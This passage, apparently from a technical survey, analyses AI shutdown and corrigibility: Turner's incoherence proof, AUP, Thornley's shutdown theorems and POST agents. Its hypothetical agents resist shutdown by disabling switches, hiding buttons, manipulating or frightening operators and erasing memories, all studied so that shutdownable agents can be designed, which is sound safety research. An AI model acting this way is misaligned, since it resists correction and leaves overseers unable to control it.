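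With n such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding it. The partners also remain compatible with training, because the exchanges affect only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training. To guarantee this, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

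The counting theorem comes from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extended the argument beyond optimal policies. The theorem applies whenever an agent's way of deciding is "retargetable", which roughly means that permuting the contents of its goal can redirect its choice. Turner and Tadepalli show that a range of decision procedures are retargetable, including some that learn from experience.

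The fraction n/(n + 1) becomes a probability if we also assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this one does not. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. She has learned sound moral judgement from experience, even if none of that experience involved an albino snake, so adding bad options hardly lowers the chance that she walks away. An artificial agent might likewise have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, but if all goals compatible with its training were equally likely, it would walk away from the albino snake with a probability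 of at most 1/2, and that probability would fall with each added option.

Thorstad replies that leading systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases imperfectly, but much more reliably than the assumption implies. In the same way, an agent might infer from similar cases that it should honour a shutdown request. He allows that current training may include too few such requests, but points out that Krakovna and Kramar's model does not address that worry.

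The theorem still holds under this objection, but it loses most of its predictive value. CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point, although Krakovna and Kramar use it to illustrate their concern. If training had left the agent's goal in the new levels to chance, we would have no reason to expect it to head for the end of the level. It generalised from a feature it had learned, which happened to be the wrong one. The same could happen with shutdown, but the number of recurrent states would not show how likely it was. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that power-seeking theorems that need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that seeking power serves a wide range of goals.

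In May 2023 Turner wrote that his analysis of corrigibility was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". In his view, the analysis treats reward functions as if they were a trained system's goals and the system's policy as if it were optimal. In practice, he wrote, training usually uses reward to update the network that produces the system's behaviour.

### The incoherence proof

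The other half of Turner's analysis doesn't count reward functions, so the equal-probability objection doesn't apply to it. People want to be able to send the agent wherever they later decide, so it should be corrigible to all three policies, "go to A", "go to B" and "go to C". Each policy changes where the blue paths lead but not the agent's reward function.

Suppose the reward depends only on the letter, with rewards a, b and c for A, B and C. Strict corrigibility is then impossible even for a single policy. For "go to A", it would require a > max(a, b, c), but the maximum is always at least a.

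Weak corrigibility to "go to A" requires a ≥ b and a ≥ c, to "go to B" requires b ≥ a and b ≥ c, and to "go to C" requires c ≥ a and c ≥ b. All of these hold together only if a = b = c. Conversely, if the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, including those that accept the correction. The only agent that is weakly corrigible to all three policies is therefore indifferent to where it ends up, so it has no reason to do anything useful or to avoid interfering with the correction.

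The same inequalities explain Turner's remark that an agent you can redirect to A already wanted to go to A. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the agent accepts a correction only to A, where it would have gone anyway. The agent learns nothing new from the correction, but corrigibility is meant to let people rethink what they want. If the rewards for A and C are both 3 and the reward for B is 1, people can choose between A and C, so correction is useful again. But the designers must then balance in advance the rewards for every destination people might later choose, which Turner finds unnatural.

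Letting the reward depend on colour seems to solve the problem. Strict corrigibility to all three policies requires every blue state to give a higher reward than every red one. If each blue state gives 2 and each red state gives 1, the agent gets 2 by accepting the correction and 1 by disabling it, whichever letter people choose, so it accepts.

Turner then changes the dynamics so that people no longer correct the agent by default, but it can manipulate them into doing so. If it leaves them alone, it ends in a red state and earns 1. If it manipulates them, it ends in a blue state and earns 2. The same agent that accepted every correction under the original dynamics therefore manipulates people into correcting it under the new ones. If the rewards are reversed, the agent no longer manipulates people, but it resists correction under the original dynamics, as the table shows.

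| What people do by default | Blue pays 2, red pays 1 | Blue pays 1, red pays 2 | Both pay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent | It accepts | It disables the correction | Tie |
| Leave the agent alone | It manipulates them into correcting it | It leaves them alone | Tie |

For the agent to strictly prefer accepting "go to A" when people correct it by default, R(blue A) must be greater than the reward for every red state. For it to strictly prefer leaving people alone in the other case, when manipulation would lead to blue A, some red state must have a higher reward than blue A, so no reward function satisfies both conditions.

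A reward function over final states determines a single ranking of lotteries over those states that is coherent in the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) sense. This ranking stays the same when people's default behaviour changes. Strict corrigibility under both defaults would require the ranking to change, so Turner calls this requirement VNM-incoherent over lotteries of final states.

The conflict is more basic than the four axioms. The agent would have to strictly prefer blue A to some red state and also strictly prefer that red state to blue A. This contradiction does not depend on Continuity or Independence, and dropping Completeness would not remove it, because an agent with gaps in its ranking still cannot strictly prefer each of two states to the other.

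An agent can still be weakly corrigible under both defaults if blue A, blue B and blue C each have the same reward as the best red state. For example, all the blue states could have a reward of 2, while red A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. This agent is not indifferent to everything, since it goes to red A if nobody corrects it. But it is indifferent between accepting a correction and disabling it, and between leaving people alone and manipulating them. If the blue rewards were 2.01, it would manipulate people into correcting it, and if they were 1.99, it would disable the correction.

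The warehouse robot needed the same exact balance. Under utility indifference, any loss of utility from interfering breaks the tie. A reward that depends only on the final state cannot break the tie in that way unless the state includes a record of the interference.

Turner claimed the result only for this environment, and left open whether a more general theorem holds for all MDPs and for rewards that add up over time. The proof also relies on his classifying a letter as the same red ending whether the agent reaches it because nobody tried to correct it or by disabling a correction, so the agent must value the two equally.

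## What the incoherence result assumes about outcomes

Turner derives the contradiction by assuming that a single ranking of final states must apply both when people correct the agent by default and when they leave it alone. Critics have mostly disputed this assumption, and Turner himself looked for a way to drop it.

A reader of Turner's *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* (2021) described a simpler case with the same structure. An agent in a hallway should walk right when a switch is at R and left when it is at L. The operator flips the switch to L, then changes her mind and flips it back, so the agent passes the same spot several times. If utility depends only on the agent's position, the right end must be both better and worse than the left end. The contradiction disappears if the state description includes the switch's position.

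### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, commenting on the same post, argued that the proof works only if "outcome" means the state after the last time step. The VNM axioms also allow an outcome to be the whole sequence of events. On his reading, Turner showed that a utility function over final states cannot always produce a corrigible policy. A designer will often need a function that scores the whole sequence, perhaps including the agent's actions.

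The three-letter model supports him. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 whatever their colour, and the agent loses 5 if it disables a correction or manipulates people into making one. If people are about to send the agent to C, it gets 1 by accepting the correction and at most 3 − 5 = −2 by disabling it. If they would leave the agent alone, it gets 3 by walking to A and at most −2 by manipulating them. This agent is strictly corrigible under both defaults and for all three destinations.

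Turner had considered something similar and found that scoring the last action along with the last state makes no difference, but that a reward added up over all ten steps would let designers penalise disabling at any step. He called this "a hacky prohibition" and not a deep solution. Holtman replied that Turner may have proved that such prohibitions are necessary. Holtman sees corrigibility as a preference about the methods an agent uses, so he is not surprised that a ranking of final states cannot capture it.

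A prohibition still covers only the actions someone thought to list. The warehouse robot, for example, talked its operator out of pressing the button, which no one had thought to prohibit.

### Separating innocent endings from sabotage

Another reader objected that Turner used the same red states for an agent that behaved well when nobody corrected it and for one that disabled a correction. The reader proposed a third colour, black, for endings in which the agent neither received a correction nor disabled one. Red would then cover only agents that disabled a correction, and designers could give it the lowest reward. The reader also borrowed Holtman's compensating term, so that a corrected agent expects as much reward as it could have received in the best black state.

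Suppose black A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, every red state is worth 0, and the compensation brings a corrected agent's total to 3. When people correct the agent by default, it gets 3 for accepting correction and 0 for disabling it. When they leave the agent alone by default, it gets 3 for walking to black A and 3 for manipulating them into correcting it. The reader had already conceded that the agent had no incentive against manipulation. Turner replied that manipulation is still weakly optimal, so the agent is not strictly corrigible.

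A different choice of rewards removes the tie. Suppose black states are worth 3, blue states 2 and red states 1. An agent facing correction can reach only blue or red, so it accepts. An agent that people would leave alone can reach black by behaving well, so it has no reason to manipulate them into a correction worth only 2. This fixed ranking of final states makes the agent strictly corrigible under both defaults, because the innocent and sabotaged endings no longer count as the same outcome.

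But this agent would rather not be corrected. It gains a point if it can talk the operator out of a correction she was about to make and the ending counts as black. To prevent this, the designers must make that ending red, so the colour must depend on whether a correction was due and why it didn't happen. In a warehouse, the robot may stand in the same aisle beside the same working button in both endings, which then differ only in what it said to the operator an hour earlier.

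The extra colour therefore adds part of the history to the state. Turner's blue and red already did this to some extent, since they recorded whether people had corrected the agent. A designer can add more of the history, and if the state contains a complete record of events, every history-based utility function is also a state-based one.

The same reader gave an example in which the record is missing. A man is going to change his mind at the second time step and correct the agent. At the first time step, the agent can manipulate him into doing so and then erase his memory of the manipulation. The final state is the same whether or not the agent manipulates him, so an agent that scores only final states is indifferent and will sometimes manipulate him.

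### Why complete histories exclude nothing

If outcomes are complete histories, the VNM axioms no longer rule out any behaviour. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any deterministic policy π, let u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.
2. An agent that follows π gets 1 with certainty and no history is worth more than 1, so π is optimal.

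The proof assumes nothing about the dynamics, so it holds whether or not people correct the agent by default. Any policy with some chance of departing from π scores less than 1, so any other optimal policy differs from π only in situations that never arise.

For some utility function, the best policy is to wait beside the button, shut down on command and never mislead the operator, so a coherent agent can be corrigible. For some other utility function, the best policy is to cut the button's wire. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises expected utility for some utility function.

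In a fixed environment, any policy can be represented as optimal without treating complete histories as outcomes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that in any MDP, every policy is optimal for some ordinary reward function. If the policy is deterministic, some reward function makes it the only optimal policy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function against a common argument about advanced AI. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning: not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts that this is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts also holds that coherence arguments imply a force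 towards such behaviour, even if they do not strictly entail it.

For corrigibility, the two-line proof refutes only the most literal version of the anti-naturality claim.

### Looking for a middle ground

The claim that corrigibility is anti-natural is therefore true but narrow if outcomes are final states without a record of the past, and false if they are complete histories. A substantive version of the claim would have to specify a class of utility functions between these extremes and give a reason, independent of corrigibility, to expect capable agents to have utility functions in that class. It would then be worth knowing whether any corrigible agent has one.

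One participant in the discussion of Turner's post thought that none of the standard classes of utility function was suitable. Functions over sequences of actions and observations are too broad, because they can assign different values to sequences of actions with identical effects. They are also too narrow, as are functions over states, because they cannot assign value to what would have happened in other circumstances. Whether people control a robot depends on what it would do if they pressed the button. If nobody presses it, an obedient robot and one that would have fought back may produce the same history. A function over whole policies can assign these robots different values, but the class of such functions is even larger than the class of functions over sequences of actions and observations, which already ruled out no behavior.

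A commenter on Shah's argument suggested a different restriction. An agent might care about history, but if it prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another, it should not prefer the reverse for two hours. The commenter thought this would rule out the function that scores 1 for following a policy and 0 for anything else. To save the anti-naturality claim, the restriction would also have to rule out a penalty for disabling a button, and it is not obvious that it would.

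The usual objection to history-based constructions is that they are contrived. An agent cannot use the 0-or-1 function to work out what to do, because the function contains a complete copy of the policy, which must already specify what to do in every situation. One critic calls it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

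Turner made a milder version of this complaint about a suggestion he relayed, which assigns 0 to any history containing the disable action and otherwise gives a positive reward that depends on the final state. This mostly solves the three-letter problem, though manipulation can still tie for best. Turner objected that the suggestion simply picks out the bad action without any counterfactual reasoning.

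The objection that an agent's preferences are contrived is much stronger against a copied policy than against a short rule. A rule against disabling the button takes one line to state, and the agent still has to plan everything else for itself. People who refuse to lie even when a lie would benefit them have preferences of roughly this kind, and we don't usually consider them incoherent. Critics of such rules need a reason to expect that very capable planners won't have them.

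Holtman thought that the VNM axioms constrain behaviour only weakly, and suspected that Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean something that almost always gives an agent an incentive to preserve itself. If so, Turner's theorem formalises a different claim from the one Turner quoted.

Some defenders of coherence arguments find the missing reason in how developers train AI. They argue that training that grades later outcomes removes strategies that keep returning to where they started, so the remaining strategies will tend to act like an agent with consistent preferences over outcomes. A sceptic answered with the example of teenagers who trade on a pretend stock market but care only about making the prices show their favourite numbers. They would pass up obvious profits, and coherence theorems would describe their trading badly. The reply was that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving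 the market to players with coherent strategies.

This argument can fill the gap, but it has become an empirical argument about selection. A market selects for money, but a developer who grades results and also marks down every attempt to tamper with the off-switch is selecting for more than results. The VNM theorem can't settle whether that would be enough.

### A penalty that depends on the dynamics

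Turner himself avoided the result by letting the reward change with the environment. He had already worked on a method that does this, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed AUP for agents with misspecified rewards. Such an agent might break expensive factory equipment before anyone can correct its reward function, and correcting the function afterwards does not undo the damage.

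The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. The attainable utility Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could expect on goal Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the resulting reward are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

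Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to keep an agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" (AUP) tests shutdown in a small gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two time steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. It cannot both reach the goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome is for it to let the episode end without the reward. A standard learning agent disables the switch, while the full version of AUP leaves it alone.

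Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost every goal, because an agent that is off can pursue none of them. Penalizing that gain gives the agent a reason to accept a shutdown that is already coming. The penalty also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when none is coming.

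The agent also has to look far enough ahead. After one idle step it could still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison captures little of the shutdown's effect. Turner and colleagues put the penalty in this case at 1, instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor γ of 0.996. The full version therefore uses a model of the environment to compare taking the action and then doing nothing until step nine with doing nothing throughout.

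| Agent | What it penalises | Result in Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Any change compared with doing nothing from now on, looking ahead | Leaves the switch alone |
| Model-free AUP | Any change compared with doing nothing for one step | Disables it unless λ is above 1 |
| Decrease AUP | Only losses of ability | Disables it |
| Starting-state AUP | Any change compared with the starting state | Disables it unless λ is above 1 |
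| Inaction AUP | Any change compared with never having acted | Leaves the switch alone |

Raising λ above 1 does not fix the weaker versions, because an agent with a penalty that large never reaches the goal square to finish a task. Inaction AUP has a different defect. In another test, an agent using it saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

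A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off at λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiment. Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth about 100 to an agent that stays on and 0 to one that is off. Scale is calculated only one step ahead, so it is also about 100 per goal. Disabling the switch then incurs a penalty of about 0.67. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, which also removes the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so the penalty reduces the reward of 1 to 0.33. The whole plan yields about −0.34, while waiting for shutdown yields 0. With λ at 0.4, the plan would yield 0.2, and the agent would disable the switch.

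For the three-letter model, Turner's penalty compares the value the agent could attain from its final state with the value it could attain from the state it would have reached by doing nothing, averaged over the auxiliary goals. It treats the agent as if it could go on acting after the episode ends. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each giving a reward of 1 for every step spent at a different letter, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A corrected agent stuck at A can attain 10 for the A goal and 0 for the other two. A free agent at A can attain 10, 9 and 8.1 for the A, B and C goals, because B is one step away and C is two.

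| What people do by default | Where doing nothing leads | Penalty for being corrected to A | Penalty for being free at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent to A | Stuck at A | 0 | 5.7 |
| Leave the agent alone | Free at B | 6.7 | 1.0 |

If the letters are worth 3, 2 and 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the agent accepts the correction in the first case and gets a reward of 3. In the second case, it walks to A and gets about 2, whereas manipulating people into correcting it would give it −3.7. The agent strictly prefers the corrigible action in both cases, which no fixed reward over Turner's final states allows.

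This does not violate the VNM axioms. In any one environment, the agent maximises R_AUP and ranks the available lotteries coherently. When people's default behaviour changes, the attainable utilities change and so does the ranking. Turner's explanation is that the dynamics contain information about what people want. If an operator is about to correct the agent, her intention affects what happens when the agent does nothing, and the penalty reflects this without anyone having to write it into the reward.

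Turner nevertheless wrote that AUP "falls far short" of robust corrigibility. It gives the right incentive in a fairly narrow range of situations, where inaction leads to immediate shutdown. If the operator would press the button only after the agent's lookahead ends, the comparison does not include the shutdown.

The method also treats whatever happens by default as though people wanted it. Suppose the shutdown button is broken and the operator hasn't noticed. If the robot does nothing, it keeps running. Telling her would lead to a repair and then a shutdown, so AUP penalises the robot for telling her. This penalty conflicts with the informal requirement that a corrigible agent repair its safety measures or report that they are broken. Nayebi later uses a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs as one part of a larger design.

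### Doubts about rewards and about the axioms

In 2023, Turner judged the analysis irrelevant in practice. He also expected the post to harm the intuitions of anyone who had not understood that reward is not what a trained system aims at. In his view, a reward signal often works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, strengthening or weakening the computations that produced the behaviour.

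If he is right, the choice between scoring states, actions and histories is a choice about the training signal, and the trained system's preferences may be quite different from what that signal rewards. A network trained only on final results might still pick up a habit of leaving switches alone, and one penalised for disabling switches might learn to leave alone only the kinds it met in training. Turner's proof still applies to any agent that ranks final states in the way it describes, but we can't tell from a reward function whether training has produced such an agent.

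A broader dispute about the axioms began in September 2025 under the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduced MIRI's case. The post quoted, from memory, a sentence from an earlier draft of MIRI's text. It gave technical intuitions from this research as the real reason MIRI was so confident that the problem is hard. If that confidence comes from toy models, the assumptions in those models matter a great deal.

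Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, called VNM rationality "a dead-end". He thought corrigibility becomes hard to reason about, or even unsolvable, in a toy environment that assumes VNM rationality and a clean separation between beliefs and goals. Another critic said that research that could support MIRI's confidence would look like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different setting and identifying the ways around any impossibility theorem.

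Defenders answered that the VNM theorems are the best available for modelling rational agents. One compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, which has flaws, but whose predictions people shouldn't dismiss at will. Kulveit replied that the axioms describe humans, states, corporations and language models poorly. He suggested information-theoretic bounded rationality as a better starting point, though not the final answer, because it accounts for the computation that decisions require. Others pointed out that physicists know when Newton's theory applies, but no similar rule exists for VNM.

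If outcomes are complete histories, no observation could count against VNM, because some utility function fits any behaviour. This explains how Holtman could call the axioms weak while Kulveit's side called the assumptions too strong. The axioms constrain behaviour little until someone specifies what counts as an outcome, but the toy models add restrictive assumptions about the form of the utility function. Critics of MIRI's case therefore have better grounds for disputing those added assumptions than for disputing the VNM theorem.

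The defenders' best challenge was to ask for a design that is very intelligent, does not satisfy the VNM axioms, and has goals that people can switch with a button without the known failures. A commenter answered with Elliott Thornley's proposal to give up Completeness, but noted that such an agent also needs a decision rule and that only some rules would keep it shutdownable.

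## Thornley's shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley arrived at the idea of giving up Completeness through three theorems. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are looser than the five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, since they leave out subagents. Thornley starts with conditions on an agent's preferences rather than a utility function, and proves that an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of them. He then examines the conditions to find one that designers could safely drop.

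### From a preference to interference

The First Theorem concerns a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent has three actions. If it chooses Leave, the probability that the shutdown button is pressed is g. Prevent lowers this probability to f, and Cause raises it to h, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. The actions affect only this probability, not what happens once the button is pressed or left unpressed.

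The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses the prediction to work out which lottery each present action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories, or complete sequences of states and actions, that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
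- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent does not care if probability moves between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- Transitivity, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the button unpressed and Cause if it prefers the button pressed.

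Suppose the warehouse robot prefers a full night's work to shutdown, and f, g and h are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. By Backward Induction, it treats Prevent as a 0.9 chance of a full night, Leave as a 0.6 chance and Cause as a 0.2 chance. A full night after Prevent and a full night after Leave differ slightly as trajectories, because the robot has hidden the button in only one of them. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the robot indifferent between such trajectories, and the condition on shifted probabilities extends this to lotteries. By Transitivity, the robot then prefers a full night after any of the three actions to shutdown after any of them, and by Option Set Independence, this preference does not depend on which options are available. Only the chances of a full night still differ, so by Better Chances the robot always chooses Prevent.

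The proof does not use utilities or assume Completeness or Continuity, and a very slight preference for the full night is enough. Outcomes here are complete histories, which include any tampering by the agent, so the theorem excludes some behaviour only because one of its conditions requires the agent to ignore that tampering.

### Why a useful agent will care when it shuts down

An agent with no preference about the button would escape the First Theorem, but the Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent that satisfies these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y. By Completeness, it must be indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds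 with X and Y exchanged.

Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory can be short or long and contain 0 to 5 facts, and between trajectories of equal length it prefers the one with more facts. This gives 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. For each short trajectory, the agent can be indifferent between it and at most one long one, so it is indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more it has a preference, and by the First Theorem it will interfere with the button if it gets the chance. An agent that made fewer distinctions would have fewer such preferences, but it would also be worse at finding facts.

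One might hope that interference would usually cost too much time and energy to be worthwhile. The Third Theorem addresses this by way of patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Suppose utility is the number of facts the agent discovers at each step, and the agent has these two preferences:

1. It prefers 40 facts now and 62 later to 50 now and 50 later.
2. It prefers 50 now and 50 later to 60 now and 38 later.

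Completeness leaves three cases when the agent compares 50 facts at each step with 50 facts followed by shutdown. If it prefers to continue, Transitivity implies that it also prefers 40 facts followed by 62 to 50 followed by shutdown, so it would give up 10 facts now to avoid shutting down. If it prefers shutdown, Transitivity implies that it also prefers 50 facts followed by shutdown to 60 followed by 38, so it would give up 10 facts now to bring shutdown about. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

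In general, the theorem takes a trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i and j are the utilities at two steps and a, b and c are the utilities at the steps around them. A patient agent would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one, and would not take an extra e earlier if that meant losing le later. In the example, e is 10 and both k and l are 1.2. If the agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and a condition that lets a list of utilities stand for a trajectory, then at least one of the following holds:

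- It prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩.
- It prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

The more patient the agent, the closer k and l can be to 1, and the larger the sacrifice e for a given later gain or loss. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will give up all 50 to delay shutdown long enough to find the 101. Developers could train impatient agents, but the less patient an agent is, the less useful it can generally be. They would also have to ensure that interfering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

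### Training an agent to dislike tampering

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation looks like the easiest condition to give up. Holtman's answer to Turner also applies to the First Theorem. A utility function over histories can represent an agent that strictly prefers to leave the button alone, so the theorem does not show that corrigibility conflicts with VNM-coherence.

Thornley defends the condition with an argument about training. Suppose developers give an agent less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it reliably lets people through. The agent may have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only an aversion to blocking. A capable agent could also mislead people about its behaviour, make promises or threats, enlist other agents, build a decoy button, or create a version of itself that ignores the button. Developers could train against each of these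 methods and still not know whether the agent would avoid a new one. He sees no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, so he thinks the agent is more likely to learn separate aversions to particular methods. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may even make sacrifices to find a method that those aversions do not cover.

The aversion might also be too weak. An agent could behave well throughout training and then meet an opportunity so much better than any before that it outweighs the agent's aversion to tampering. Thornley concludes that the aversion can be at most part of a solution. This doubt about current methods is reasonable, but it is not a theorem, and better tools for inspecting trained systems could reduce it.

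Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds but drops it when he asks. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat, and its preference conditional on the request is to obey. He therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes two things.

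A request may change the agent's beliefs. Suppose a night's work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the robot sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that its work will start a fire worth −2,000. Carrying on is then worth about 8. If an urgent request raises the chance to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth about −10, and the robot prefers to be off. The request also becomes part of the history, so an agent that respects people's wishes may be indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked it for anything and still strongly dislike tampering after a request. Thorstad argues that to make the theorem support worries about catastrophe, Thornley would have to show that agents will be badly confused about people's preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Showing that it is hard to make an agent that always does what people want would not be enough.

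This reply weakens the inference from the theorem to a prediction about real systems, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the robot that fears a fire still satisfies the theorem, so it will reliably try to cause the button to be pressed. Thorstad accepts this behaviour because he drops Thornley's requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown. Second, an agent that obeys requests but would rather not receive them has an incentive to keep people from making them, just as a dog that expects to be asked for its find may take it behind the sofa first. The agent's respect for people's wishes might also stop it from doing this, but then Thornley's question about generality returns. An agent that values a request as evidence, however, has a reason to hear it, which is the idea behind the off-switch game.

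### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own exit is to give up Completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. POST has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories.
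2. It lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

Preferences here are defined by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

The fact-finding agent can now prefer 5 facts to 4 at either length and still lack a preference in all 36 pairings of short with long. This gap in its ranking differs from indifference because improving one option does not create a preference. People have such gaps too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley concedes that people form a preference if one option gets bad enough, whereas a POST-agent never forms one between short and long.

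The proofs of the Second and Third Theorems rely on Completeness, so these theorems do not apply to a POST-agent, whose preferences are incomplete. The First Theorem does not rely on Completeness, but it applies only if the agent prefers that the button be pressed or prefers that it not be pressed, and a POST-agent has neither preference. In Thornley's original setting, where the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button, a POST-agent could still choose Prevent at random. The proposal therefore also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, when an action could lead to trajectories of different lengths.

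Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies such a rule, which he calls Neutrality+. It applies to two lotteries X and Y that give some positive probability to each length in the same finite set L. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l. The agent always chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summing over every l in L.

The sum does not include the probabilities of the lengths. Suppose the robot achieves 3 if it shuts down early and 10 if it works all night, and interfering with the button takes time that lowers either figure by 1.

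| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Value if early | Value if full night | Expected utility | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.4 | 3 | 10 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 11 |
| Frighten the operator | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 11 |

An expected-utility maximiser hides the button, but the neutral robot leaves it alone for any values of the three probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If interference had no downside, the sums would be equal, as they are under utility indifference. But an agent with the compensating term of Soares and colleagues plans as if the button will not be pressed, whereas the neutral robot also cares how well it does if the night is cut short.

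### The money pump against incomplete preferences

The standard argument that a rational agent must have complete preferences is a money pump. Suppose a POST-agent is due to have a short trajectory with 5 facts. Someone offers it a long trajectory with 3 facts instead, and it may accept because it has no preference between the two. It may then accept an offer to swap the long trajectory for a short one with 4 facts. It would end up with 4 facts instead of 5 in a trajectory of the same length. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid it, and then it would care when it shut down.

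Thornley answers that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. An agent that has given up 5 facts on a short trajectory then refuses to end up with 4. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because the agent's preference between two options then depends on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can choose this way, and it plainly can. He leaves open whether incomplete preferences are fully rational. But because a resolute agent does not suffer sure losses, he does answer the more practical version of the anti-naturality claim, that pressure to avoid such losses would push capable agents towards complete preferences.

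### Training agents to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested whether ordinary training methods can produce POST in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their agents collect coins in small gridworlds and shut down after a set number of steps, unless they step on a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button first. The agent should press the button half the time and, whether or not it does, collect the most valuable coin it can reach before shutdown.

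The researchers used a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. On run i, a coin of value c earns

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

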